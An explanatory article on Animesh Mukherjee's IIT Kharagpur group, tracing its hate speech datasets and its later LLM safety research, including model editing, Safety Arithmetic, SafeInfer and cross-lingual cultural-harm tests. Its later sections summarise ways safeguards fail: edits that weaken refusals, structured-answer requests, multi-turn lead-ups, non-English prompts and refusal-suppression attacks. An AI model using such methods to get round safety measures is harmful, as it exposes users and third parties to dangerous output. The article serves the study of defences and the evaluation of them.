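# Animesh Mukherjee's research group at IIT Kharagpur and its influence on AI safety research in India

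## The group and its hate speech research, 2018 to 2023

Animesh Mukherjee is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, an engineering university in West Bengal. Around 2018, he and his students began to study hate speech on social media. From about 2023, part of the group turned to AI safety, studying how large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come to produce harmful text and how to reduce it.

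Mukherjee's early research was far from both hate speech and AI safety. According to his home page, *Animesh Mukherjee*, his doctorate at Kharagpur was on the self-organisation of human speech sounds, or how languages come to have the sets of sounds they use. He then held a research post in a complex systems laboratory at the ISI Foundation in Italy from 2009 to 2011, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. An IIT Kharagpur profile from about 2016 still describes complex networks as central to his interests. He calls his current work "content governance", which covers harmful posts, fairness in online shops and face recognition, and the upkeep of Wikipedia.

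The group is a loose network of Mukherjee, his current and former students, and their regular co-authors. Its hate speech researchers release code and data under the name Hate-ALERT. The Hate-ALERT site lists Mukherjee and his Kharagpur colleague Pawan Goyal as principal investigators, and Binny Mathew, Punyajoy Saha, Mithun Das and Somnath Banerjee as doctoral students.

Mathew started a PhD under Mukherjee and Goyal in June 2016, according to Mathew's page, *Binny Mathew*, and led the early work on replies to hate speech and on explaining classifiers' decisions. Saha joined in May 2018 while an undergraduate elsewhere and started a PhD in January 2020, according to Saha's own page, *Punyajoy Saha*. He studied fear speech and how to generate replies to hate speech automatically. Das worked on abuse in Indian languages and in memes and video. All three have since finished their PhDs. Goyal's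 student list, IIT Kharagpur's *Current Students*, includes Mathew among the graduates, and The Portobello Bookshop's *Punyajoy Saha* describes Saha and Das as having doctorates and as co-authors, with Mukherjee, of the book *Online Hate Speech*. Neither source lists where the three went to work next.

### Answering hate, and explaining a verdict

Counterspeech opposes hateful speech by replying to it instead of deleting it. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, a paper for a 2019 conference. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "I hate Jews" and picked out by hand videos attacking Jews, Black people or LGBT people. Five student annotators then read 13,924 direct replies to the videos and marked 6,898 (49.5%) as counterspeech. Two people read each comment and a third settled disputes. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance level,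 1 is perfect).

The annotators also sorted the counterspeech into eight types. About four in ten of these comments used hostile language, twice as many as used any other type, and Mathew and colleagues thought hostility unlikely to calm anyone down. Counterspeech drew more likes than other comments. The most-liked type was "affiliation", where the writer claims common ground with the speaker, as when a gay Christian answers a preacher. Likes measure other viewers' approval, not whether the hateful speaker changed course. The 49.5% figure does not apply to YouTube as a whole, because the team chose videos for their open hatred. The best automatic detector reached an F1 score of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

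The group created HateXplain, its best-known dataset, to address a problem with detectors of this kind. A classifier can learn to react to words like "gay" or "Muslim" regardless of what the post means, and its accuracy score may not reveal this. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) therefore collected reasons along with labels. They took 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated rival, and had three crowd workers judge each one. The workers labelled the post hateful, offensive or normal, named the community under attack, and highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. These highlights, called "rationales", averaged about five and a half words in a post of 23. The majority label was hateful for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814. The team left out the remaining 919 posts because all three workers disagreed on them.

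The rationales can also go into training. Each worker's highlighting becomes a row of ones and zeros, one per token (a word or piece of a word). The team averaged the rows for a post and rescaled the average into weights that add up to one. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes comparable weights of its own: small units called attention heads decide how much each token contributes to the summary on which the verdict rests. Training then reduces two errors at once,

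total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss,

where the attention loss grows as the model's weighting departs from the human one, and λ sets how much that matters.

To score the explanations, Mathew and colleagues checked how well a model's most heavily weighted words matched the words humans had highlighted. They also measured "sufficiency", which is the model's confidence on the full post minus its confidence when given only those heavily weighted words. A low figure means those words were enough. The following results are for explanations taken from the attention weights.

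| Model | Accuracy | Bias score (higher is better) | Match with human highlights (F1) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, labels only | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.369 | 0.001 |
| The same, with rationales | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.506 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.497 | 0.057 |
| BERT, with rationales | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.411 | 0.160 |

The most accurate and least biased model had the worst sufficiency score of any the team tested. Training BERT on human reasons made its stated reasons look less human. The same training made a simpler network's reasons look more human, but that network was seven points less accurate. Some of BERT's poor result came from the method used to extract its explanations. When the team used LIME, a tool that alters the input and measures how the model's verdict changes, the same BERT model's sufficiency score improved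 to 0.004. These results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's explanations, and that two ways of extracting an explanation can disagree badly.

The crowd workers who labelled HateXplain often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement, though this was higher than for comparable datasets. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a new model disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and that two researchers who reviewed those posts found 335 of the labels doubtful. That is about one in six test posts, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the posts where the model and label agreed. Researchers still use the dataset, as in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

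### Fear speech

Saha mainly studied fear speech, which hate speech detectors tend to miss. Fear speech aims to make readers afraid of an ethnic or religious group, often with invented history or statistics and without insults. In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) looked for it in Indian politics. They joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups and gathered 2.7 million text messages between August 2018 and August 2019, a period that included a national election. Annotators labelled 4,782 distinct messages that mentioned Muslims and found 1,142 cases of fear speech. Including near-identical copies, there were 7,845 fear speech posts.

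Fear speech messages reached more groups than the other messages about Muslims and stayed in circulation longer. A tenth of the users who posted them accounted for about 90% of the posts. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, rated them 0.48 on average, against 0.57 for hate speech, and an existing hate speech model achieved an F1 of only 0.49 on them. Only about half the messages that the team's best classifier flagged were fear speech, so the team did not use it to analyse the wider data. In a survey run through Facebook advertisements, people in fear speech groups seemed more inclined to believe such claims, but only 119 people answered and the difference was not statistically significant.

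Two years later the group studied fear speech on Gab, in a paper published in *PNAS*. Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, had about 10,000 posts labelled by hand, trained a BERT-based classifier on them, and used it to identify some 400,000 fear speech and 700,000 hate speech posts in a much larger archive. They then compared 479 users who posted fear speech most heavily with 483 who posted hate speech most heavily. The fear speech users had more followers and were more central in the network. Users who posted neither kind made up 21% of the fear speech users' followers and 18% of the hate speech users' followers.

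The comparison relies on machine labels that were a little over 70% accurate in a spot check, and on human labels with an agreement of only 0.30. It also cannot separate the appeal of fear speech from the appeal of the people who post it. The work still reached readers outside computer science. The journalist Julia Angwin drew on it for a New York Times opinion piece, which she summarises in her newsletter, *Updates from Julia*. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a review of fear speech research, cites the *PNAS* study for the claim that fear speech often outperforms hate speech in reach.

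### Indian languages

Most of the work up to this point used English alone or English and Hindi. Das and Banerjee extended it to more Indian languages. *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection* (Das, Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2022) compared ways of transferring abuse detection between eight Indian languages. Das and Banerjee also worked with Saha to build a dataset of 10,000 Bengali posts, half of them in the Roman letters that many Bengali speakers use when typing.

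The largest dataset came from a partnership with ShareChat, an Indian social media company. In *MACD* (2022), Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues released 152,422 ShareChat comments in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, 49% of them abusive. Professional moderators labelled the comments, and their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, well above the fear speech figures, though a yes-or-no judgement of abuse is an easier task. The team also built AbuseXLMR by further training XLM-R, a multilingual model, on more than five million social media comments. With plenty of labelled data, AbuseXLMR was only slightly better than XLM-R, with an F1 of 87.9 against 86.1 in Hindi. The gain was much larger when the models were trained on one language and tested on another. Trained on Hindi and tested on Tamil, AbuseXLMR scored 86.7 and XLM-R 71.8.

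MACD is a limited sample of everyday Indian usage because the team removed comments with many Roman characters. This left the dataset with under 4% code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one sentence, although many Indians write that way. *Breaking the Silence* (2024), by outside researchers, still used the Hindi and Tamil portions to train a detector of gendered abuse.

### From classifiers to chat models

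All of these studies concern text that people wrote. A chat model writes its own, and harm enters by a different route.

Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Each wrong guess leads to small adjustments of the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour. At this stage, the model continues whatever text it is given, including harmful text. Developers then train it on requests paired with good answers, and on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers marked better and worse. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. This is a large part of safety alignment, which means training or adjusting a model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output.

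Refusal learned in this way is a tendency spread across the same weights as the model's other abilities. An odd phrasing or an unfamiliar language may fail to trigger it, and later changes to the weights may weaken it. Researchers can also change the model's answers without retraining it, by altering its activations or attention heads while it runs. Activations are temporary numbers the network computes for each piece of text, and attention heads determine which earlier tokens influence the next one.

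Researchers usually measure failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with harmful content. A model that gives harmful answers to 50 of 200 such requests has a rate of 25%. A model that refused every request would score zero, so a fair test also counts over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

Often a language model, called an LLM judge, is used instead of people to decide which answers were harmful. Its mistakes matter most when the true rate of harmful answers is low. For example, a judge might miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If 10 of 200 answers were harmful after the repair, it would catch 9 of them and add 9 or 10 false alarms, so the reported rate would be about 9% instead of 5%.

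The group first tested chat models on hate speech detection, a task it had already studied. In *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, Roy, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2023), including Saha and Mukherjee, had two OpenAI models classify posts from HateXplain and two other datasets. Telling the models which community a post targeted improved performance by about 20 to 30% on average, and adding explanations improved it by 10 to 20%. HateXplain's annotators had supplied both kinds of information by hand, but a moderator facing a new post would not have them. Roy and colleagues also argued that the posts on which the models failed amount to "jailbreak" prompts, meaning inputs that get past a model's safeguards. This uses the term too broadly, because a model that mislabels a hateful post has misjudged someone else's text without producing anything harmful itself.

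In 2024, Saha, Agrawal and colleagues tested how well four models could write counterspeech without task-specific training, in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*. ChatGPT did best on every measure. Among the older models, where the team could compare sizes, toxicity was 25% higher in larger versions. The study thus found toxicity in text meant to counter hate, a problem much closer to the concerns of the later safety work.

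### Who carried the work over

Banerjee is the clearest personal link between the two periods. In 2021 he co-wrote two papers for shared tasks in hate speech detection, according to Punyajoy Saha's dblp bibliography page. He wrote one on Urdu with Das and Saha, and one on English and Indian languages with Das, Saha and two others. Mukherjee co-wrote neither. Banerjee then worked on the Bengali dataset and on MACD, and in 2024 led InfFeed, with Saha, Mathew and Mukherjee among his co-authors. InfFeed traces which training examples most influence a classifier's decision and uses them to correct doubtful labels. By then he was also writing about the safety of LLMs, often with Rima Hazra, another of Mukherjee's students.

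Saha and Mathew did not make the same move to LLM safety research. Neither co-wrote SafeInfer, a 2025 paper on safety alignment that ML Anthology's *Mukherjee, Animesh* credits to Banerjee, Sayan Layek, Soham Tripathy, Shanu Kumar, Mukherjee and Hazra. Saha's listed publications run to 2025 and contain no paper on LLM safety alignment, only further work on hate speech, counterspeech and memes. dblp lists Mathew's publications up to July 2024, ending with InfFeed. So the researchers who built the group's reputation in hate speech research mostly did not write its safety papers, and the hate speech work continued alongside the safety work. A government record, India Science and Technology's *Toward promoting a safe and peaceful online world*, lists Mukherjee as leading a project on online hate from 2024 to 2027, with a budget of about 2.6 million rupees.

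The group's attention to Indian languages is the habit most likely to have carried over into the safety work, because Banerjee and Mukherjee worked on the Indian-language datasets themselves before they tested LLMs across languages. The practice of building a new dataset for each new question also carried over, but it is common across the field, so it is weak evidence that the safety work grew out of the hate speech research. Human annotation carried over less, since the hate speech papers depended on people reading thousands of posts, whereas the safety papers rely heavily on LLM judges.

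Some technical similarities between the group's hate speech research and its later safety work probably don't show that one led to the other. HateXplain trained a model's attention to match text that people had highlighted. Later safety work from the group also involves attention, but it selects attention heads to change what a model writes rather than to explain a classification. CounterGeDi, a 2022 system by Saha, Mathew, Mukherjee and two others, is a closer match to the safety work. It used small auxiliary models to steer a text generator towards polite and less toxic replies during generation. SafeInfer also intervenes during generation, but Mukherjee is the only author the two papers share.

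## Model editing and steering, 2024 to early 2025

Two papers from early 2024 shaped the group's later safety work. Hazra, Layek and colleagues found in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* that a single edit to a model on a sensitive subject can weaken its refusals on that subject. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues found in *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* that the answer format a user requests changes how often a model refuses.

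Model editing changes a small part of a trained model's weights to alter what it says about one fact or subject. Developers want it because retraining for every new fact is expensive. Rima Hazra, Sayan Layek and Somnath Banerjee wrote the editing paper with Soujanya Poria of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Mukherjee was not a co-author. The paper introduced NicheHazardQA, a dataset of about 500 questions, most of them on six sensitive topics. Mukherjee co-wrote the paper on the form of answers, which introduced TechHazardQA, a set of about 7,745 queries across seven technical fields.

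### How strong the two findings are

Editing had a large effect on the model the team tested most, Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. Across NicheHazardQA's six topics, one edit raised the average share of unethical answers to questions about the edited topic from 28% to 59%. The damage was mostly limited to that topic, as the share for questions about other topics rose from 31% to 34%.

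The results vary considerably by topic, and each topic's figure comes from one edit and 41 to 83 questions. The team also used HarmfulQA, an older dataset on ten broader subjects. On that dataset, the share of unethical answers rose in six subjects, stayed level in two (science and technology; mathematics and logic) and fell in two (health and medicine; business and economics).

Most of the tests used one editing algorithm, ROME, which finds the layer where a model seems to store a fact and rewrites the fact there. With another algorithm, MEMIT, the NicheHazardQA average rose only from 28% to 35%. ROME edits raised it from 16% to 24% in Google's Gemma, and from 30% to 33% in a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. For these comparisons, Hazra and colleagues emphasise the share of answers that turned from ethical to unethical, which was 13% for Mistral. That figure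 leaves out the answers that improved after the edit, which offset most of the 13%.

The inserted material was also objectionable in itself, so these tests do not show that routine factual updates are dangerous. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested harmless edits using NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 harmless questions and answers. Editing Llama-2 with this material raised its attack success rate on all five test sets, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The team had picked the items for their potential to cause trouble, so ordinary edits might have a smaller effect. In a later paper, *SafeInfer*, however, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues report that editing lowered Llama-2's attack success rate on three of six test sets, in one case from 49% to 24%.

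The evidence that an answer's format affects how often it is harmful is strong for Llama-2 and weak elsewhere. Averaged over TechHazardQA's seven fields, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful content in 10% of prose answers and 47% of structured ones. The figures for the smaller Llama-2 were 24% and 83%. Mistral's model gave similar results for both formats, at 66% and 63%, perhaps because it already seldom refused in prose.

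Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, showed the opposite pattern on TechHazardQA, where 87% of its prose answers and 70% of its structured ones were harmful. On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, it followed the Llama-2 pattern, with harmful content in 29% of prose answers and 96% of structured ones. Banerjee and colleagues link to a version of Mixtral without instruction training, which would explain the frequent harmful prose on TechHazardQA but not the low rate on AdvBench.

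All of these rates are based on judgments by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. For TechHazardQA, three engineering students checked a 30% sample and agreed with GPT-4 in 97.5% of cases. The main text of the NicheHazardQA paper reports no such check. GPT-4 was generally asked whether an answer raised ethical concerns, which is a looser test than whether it would help someone cause harm. In the doctoral thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) concedes that judging one language model with another risks circularity, and that machine labels can look more neutral than they are.

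### Safety Arithmetic

Safety Arithmetic, another paper that Mukherjee did not co-author, presents a method for making a model safer after its normal training. The method changes the model's weights once, then shifts its activations every time the model runs.

To change the weights, the team first fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. They then subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights. The result is a task vector, which records how far harmful training moved each weight:

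τ = θ(harmful copy) − θ(original)

The team set all but the largest 10% of these differences to zero, which gives a trimmed vector τ′. They subtracted it from the model they wanted to repair:

θ(repaired) = θ(target) − λτ′

Here λ sets the strength, and the team used values between 2 and 3.

For example, a model with only two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, might have a harmful copy with weights 0.60 and −0.19. The task vector is (0.10, 0.01), and keeping only the larger entry gives (0.10, 0). With λ = 2, the repair moves the first weight from 0.50 to 0.30, twice as far as harmful training moved it and in the opposite direction. The second weight stays at −0.20.

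Subtracting the trimmed vector from Llama-2 lowered its attack success rate on AdvBench from 19.8% to 12.9%, while subtracting the whole vector raised it slightly, to 21.7%. Keeping a larger share of the differences also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

To find out how to shift the activations, the team took about 30 harmful questions and paired each with both a harmful and a safe answer. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in every layer, and subtracted the harmful version's activations from the safe version's. They then computed the first principal direction of these differences, which is the single direction that accounts for as much of them as possible. Call it v. While the model writes, the method adds a little of v to each activation h and rescales the result:

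h′ = h + αv

h″ = h′ × (length of h ÷ length of h′)

The team set α to 0.12. Rescaling keeps the activation at its original length, so the shift changes only its direction.

The table gives some results, in per cent, before and after the repair. Other developers had fine-tuned the models WizardMath and LlamaMath for mathematics and EvolCodeAlpaca for programming. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests. The team measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

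| Model | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8 → 6.2 | 42.4 → 11.8 | 17.8 → 8.7 |
| Mistral | 61.0 → 24.2 | 54.6 → 35.2 | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| WizardMath | 79.6 → 37.7 | 77.3 → 20.0 | 6.1 → 2.6 |
| LlamaMath | 56.7 → 15.6 | 64.2 → 24.6 | 10.4 → 7.4 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 → 51.5 | 81.2 → 65.8 | 7.4 → 5.7 |

Over-refusal fell in four of the five models and barely rose in Mistral, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more of everything. Even after the repair, though, the programming model still gave harmful answers to about half of the AdvBench prompts and two thirds of the HEx-PHI prompts.

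AdvBench and HEx-PHI are fair tests because the team did not use them to build the defence. Hazra and colleagues also report a fall from 31.6% to 5.7% for Llama-2 on NicheHazardQA, but that is not a fair test because they trained the harmful copy on every question in the dataset. The method requires training the harmful copy first, so their term "training-free" applies only to the model being repaired.

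### SafeInfer

SafeInfer, which Mukherjee co-wrote and the team presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, adjusts the target model's output during generation without changing its weights. It combines a safety vector with a correction to the next-token probabilities.

To build the safety vector, the team wrote about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions and safe answers, followed by a new question. They ran these through the model, averaged each selected attention head's output across the prompts, and summed the averages. During use, the method adds this vector, scaled by half, to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network. The team selected the heads for their influence across a range of general tasks, so they did not specifically target heads involved in refusing.

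For the correction, SafeInfer runs another model alongside the first, a copy fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At each step both models assign a probability to every possible next token. Let P be the probabilities from the model with the safety vector, and H those from the harmful copy. SafeInfer takes the larger of the two for each token, rescales these so that they add up to one, and subtracts nearly all of the result:

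C = softmax(max(log P, log H))

new score = P − 0.99 × C

Suppose, in an invented example, that only two tokens are possible. The main model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" 0.6, while the harmful copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The larger values are 0.4 and 0.9, which rescale to about 0.31 and 0.69. After the subtraction, "Sorry" scores about 0.10 and "Sure" about −0.09, so the answer now begins with "Sorry". Taking the larger value protects ordinary text. Tokens that the harmful copy rates no more probable than the main model does all lose the same fraction of their probability, so they keep their order relative to one another.

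Banerjee and colleagues also built HarmEval, a test set of about 550 questions in 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their usage policies, such as fraud, malware and privacy violations. They kept only questions that GPT-4 classed as harmful and that scored at least 0.7 on Perspective, the toxicity scorer used in the group's fear speech research, so HarmEval probably leaves out many politely worded harmful requests. The team also used HarmEval for the demonstrations and for the harmful copy's training data, and describes no separate portion for testing. SafeInfer's HarmEval result for Llama-2, a fall from 21.6% to 1.1%, is therefore weaker evidence than its results elsewhere.

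The team compared SafeInfer with two existing methods that also work during generation. SafeDecoding raises the probability of tokens that begin a refusal or warning, and Self-CD compares the model's output with and without a safety instruction. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Method | Llama-2, AdvBench | Llama-2, HEx-PHI | Llama-2, TechHazardQA | Mistral, TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
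| No defence | 20.0 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 72.4 |
| SafeDecoding | 4.9 | 6.4 | 9.1 | not tested |
| Self-CD | 3.3 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 63.6 |
| Safety vector only | 14.6 | 23.6 | 45.6 | 70.4 |
| Probability correction only | 1.9 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| SafeInfer (both) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 48.3 |

The probability correction accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. On its own, the safety vector slightly raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers on TechHazardQA, and it raised Mistral's rate on HarmEval from 35% to 46%. Adding the vector to the correction usually helped a little, but on AdvBench the correction did better alone. Even with the full method, Mistral gave harmful answers to nearly half of TechHazardQA.

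SafeInfer's clearest advantage over SafeDecoding is that it causes less over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects. SafeDecoding raised Llama-2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 17.8% to 80.3%, while SafeInfer raised it only to 20.1% and left Mistral's at 5.2%. When the team varied the strength of the safety vector on Llama-2, weaker settings increased over-refusal without reducing attack success, and stronger ones made both worse.

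Small gaps between the best methods mean little. Four people with experience in AI safety checked 40% of the answers and agreed with GPT-4 in just over 93% of cases. The disagreement rate, just under 7%, is higher than most of SafeInfer's attack success rates on Llama-2. Results also vary between papers. SafeDecoding's rate for Llama-2 on HEx-PHI is 6.4% in the SafeInfer paper and 19.8% in the Safety Arithmetic paper, which used a different instruction for GPT-4. Judging errors of this size are much too small to explain the fall from 49.1% to 3.6%, but they could easily account for a difference of two or three points.

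### Costs and robustness

Both methods had little effect on general ability in the team's tests. Safety Arithmetic lowered Llama-2's MMLU score from 46.9% to 45.6% and Mistral's from 62.0% to 60.1%. SafeInfer lowered each model's score by less than half a point. These tests mostly use multiple-choice questions or school mathematics, so they could miss a decline in the quality of longer answers.

The methods differ much more in the computing resources they need to run. Once the weights have been repaired, Safety Arithmetic adds only one vector per layer for each token, which is trivial compared with the model's other calculations. SafeInfer has to keep the harmful copy in memory and run it throughout generation. In a longer preprint, *SafeInfer* (2024), the team reduced the number of model calls with speculative sampling, which drafts several tokens using little compute and then checks them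 together. This sped up generation in a test on 100 HarmEval questions, but the method still needs the extra model. Banerjee lists GPU memory among the thesis's limitations because smaller organisations may not be able to afford it.

Both defences also require access to the weights, so a company that only rents a model over the internet cannot apply them. Anyone who has the weights can omit or attack them. Hazra and colleagues tested Safety Arithmetic against a published attack that alters a model's internals to suppress refusal. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack raised the defended Llama-2's rate of harmful responses from 8.2% to 19.5%. The rate for an undefended Llama-2 under the same attack was 26.4%, so the defence remained only partly effective.

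SafeInfer did better against five methods of getting past safeguards by rewording the request. These methods succeeded on 29% to 52% of AdvBench requests against the undefended Llama-2, and on at most 7% against SafeInfer. But all five predate SafeInfer, and a determined attacker would look for a method that works against it. Banerjee accepts that users may still find exploits, and that changes during generation cannot remove every problem from a model's original training. Banerjee co-authored both defences and so is not an independent judge of them, but authors have little reason to overstate such weaknesses.

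Llama-2 and the original Mistral date from 2023, and the team tested Safety Arithmetic on no model with more than seven billion weights, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about the models people use in 2026. The thesis includes examples from a somewhat newer model, Alibaba's Qwen. In these, Qwen gave harmful answers in Bengali, Bulgarian and Hindi with Safety Arithmetic, and safe ones with Soteria, the group's later method for steering a model language by language. Banerjee chose the examples to illustrate Soteria's advantage, so they show that Safety Arithmetic can fail outside English but not how often it does.

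## Safety across languages and cultures, 2024 to 2026

A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Bengali or Hindi. Most refusal training examples are in English, so a Bengali request triggers a refusal only if the model represents it similarly enough to those examples. Models are also trained on far less Bengali than English, and older tokenisers, the programs that cut text into units for the model, handle many non-Latin scripts badly. A model can therefore process Bengali well enough to answer a dangerous question without reliably detecting that it is dangerous. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) add in *Soteria* that translating requests into English before filtering them, a common workaround, can distort their content.

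Cultural harm is a separate problem that arises even in conversations entirely in English. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) use the term for damage done by misrepresenting, marginalising or erasing a culture's beliefs, practices, language or identity. One of their examples is fashion advice that treats the keffiyeh, an Arab headscarf, as an accessory. The advice may seem harmless to some readers but disrespectful to those who know the scarf's significance.

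The group wrote five papers on these problems between 2024 and 2026, all co-authored by Mukherjee. The experiments tested open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

### Edits that stay in one language

If a developer corrects a fact in English, such as by replacing Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, the model may still give the old answer in Tamil. Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Breaking Boundaries*. They took about 550 edits from each of two standard datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE, and translated them into seven other languages with Google Translate. They then applied ROME and MEMIT, two existing editing algorithms the group had used before.

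Two of the paper's terms come from the group's 2022 study of abuse detection. "Each language for itself" means editing the model and questioning it in the same language. "Each language for others" means editing it in one language and questioning it in another. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits after which the model produced the new answer. The results for European languages are for Mistral, and those for each Indian language are for a model specialised in that language.

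| Language of the question | Edited in that language, ROME / MEMIT | Edited in English, ROME / MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| German | 83 / 73 | 50 / 54 |
| Spanish | 81 / 78 | 57 / 56 |
| Italian | 86 / 80 | 47 / 44 |
| French | 83 / 79 | 49 / 51 |
| Hindi | 2 / 45 | 56 / 2 |
| Tamil | 12 / 48 | 0 / 1 |
| Kannada | 21 / 14 | 1 / 0 |

About half of the edits made in English carried over to the European languages, but almost none carried over to Tamil or Kannada. The Hindi results are hard to explain by anything about the language, because ROME worked far better from English than from Hindi, while MEMIT did the reverse. The Indian languages were also tested on different models from the European ones, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the model. On a harder test, which asked the model to reason from the new fact, success on CounterFact was at most 4% in every language,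 so that failure is not specific to Indian languages.

The team also tried merging the three Indian-language models into one. They computed a task vector for each model and combined the vectors with TIES, a method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. In the merged model, 95% of MEMIT edits made and tested in English succeeded. For edits made and tested in the same Indian language, the success rate was 7% in Hindi, 1% in Tamil and 0% in Kannada, all lower than in the separate models. Edits made in English worked in the three Indian languages at most 1% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the specialised models may represent the same content in mismatched ways, so that merging them pulls the representations further apart, but they did not test this.

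These experiments concern facts and not refusals. They do give a reason to test any safety repair separately in each language.

### Measuring cultural harm

The Cultural Kaleidoscope team, which included researchers from Microsoft in India, built its test questions around 11 cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English (US), German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. One figure caption gives the number as 12, and Banerjee's thesis repeats it, but the paper's text and tables have 11. The caption may have confused the number of cultures with the number of topics, which include religion, migration and corruption. The seed questions came from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs.

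For the "global" set, a language model without safety training wrote 25 hostile questions from each seed. GPT-4 and Perspective, the toxicity scorer, filtered them. Seven undergraduates per culture then voted on whether each question made sense and concerned cultural harm, and the majority decision left about 625 questions. The team applied each question to every culture by adding an opening such as "Specifically in Bengali culture". For the "local" set, the team started with subjects that are sensitive in one culture, such as the partition of Bengal, and produced about 5,640 different questions.

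The tests used a small part of this material, with 74 global questions for each culture and 348 local questions in all. Banerjee and colleagues report choosing the 74 because most of their nine models had answered them harmfully. That doesn't fit their results, because the average attack success rate is about 27%, and it would be above 50% if most models had failed on every question. Perhaps the team used a looser test of harm when choosing the questions.

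GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers, and four people with experience in AI safety settled disagreements. Seven of the nine models did worse on the local questions. Mistral's attack success rate was 18% on the global set and 72% on the local one, and Llama-3's was 35% and 83%. The team attributes the difference to safety training that rarely covers the sensitivities of individual cultures.

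The pattern changed when the team led up to each question over five to eight turns of conversation. Eight models then did worse on the global questions, and eight did better on the local ones. When the researchers read the local conversations, they found that many loaded questions seemed normal after the neutral ones. A judge reading the whole exchange may have been more lenient for the same reason, which could explain part of the improvement.

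### Preference training

To reduce cultural harm, the team built a preference dataset from about 18,600 new hostile questions and 6,700 harmless ones. The paper's abstract credits "feedback from diverse annotators", but models chose the preferred answers to the hostile questions. In some pairs, a safe answer from a Llama model was preferred to a harmful one from Mistral. In the others, both answers were safe and GPT-4 picked the better one. The training therefore taught models a standard of respect that came from Llama and GPT-4, and members of the cultures concerned might dispute it.

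The team compared two ways of training on these pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no frozen copy. It trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer and adds a penalty if the rejected one remains too likely:

loss = −log P(preferred) − λ log σ(log(odds(preferred) ÷ odds(rejected)))

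Here odds means P ÷ (1 − P), σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent, for single questions.

| Model | Global: before | DPO | ORPO | Local: before | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (4 billion weights) | 9.3 | 32.6 | 3.1 | 35.6 | 56.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 3.1 | 72.0 | 38.7 | 2.4 |
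| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 36.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 35.0 | 14.1 | 2.2 |

ORPO worked well on all three models, while DPO made Phi, a small Microsoft model, considerably worse. The paper's headline result is a fall for Mistral from 71.96% to 3.07%, but this compares the local set before training with the global set after it. Banerjee repeats the result in a 2026 summary of the doctorate. On the local set alone, the figure fell to 2.35%, so the mistake slightly understates the improvement.

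Banerjee and colleagues attribute ORPO's advantage to its penalty. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers could matter just as much, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Over-refusal on XSTest hardly changed, but XSTest is a general test and might not detect that a model had started to refuse honest questions about dowry or caste.

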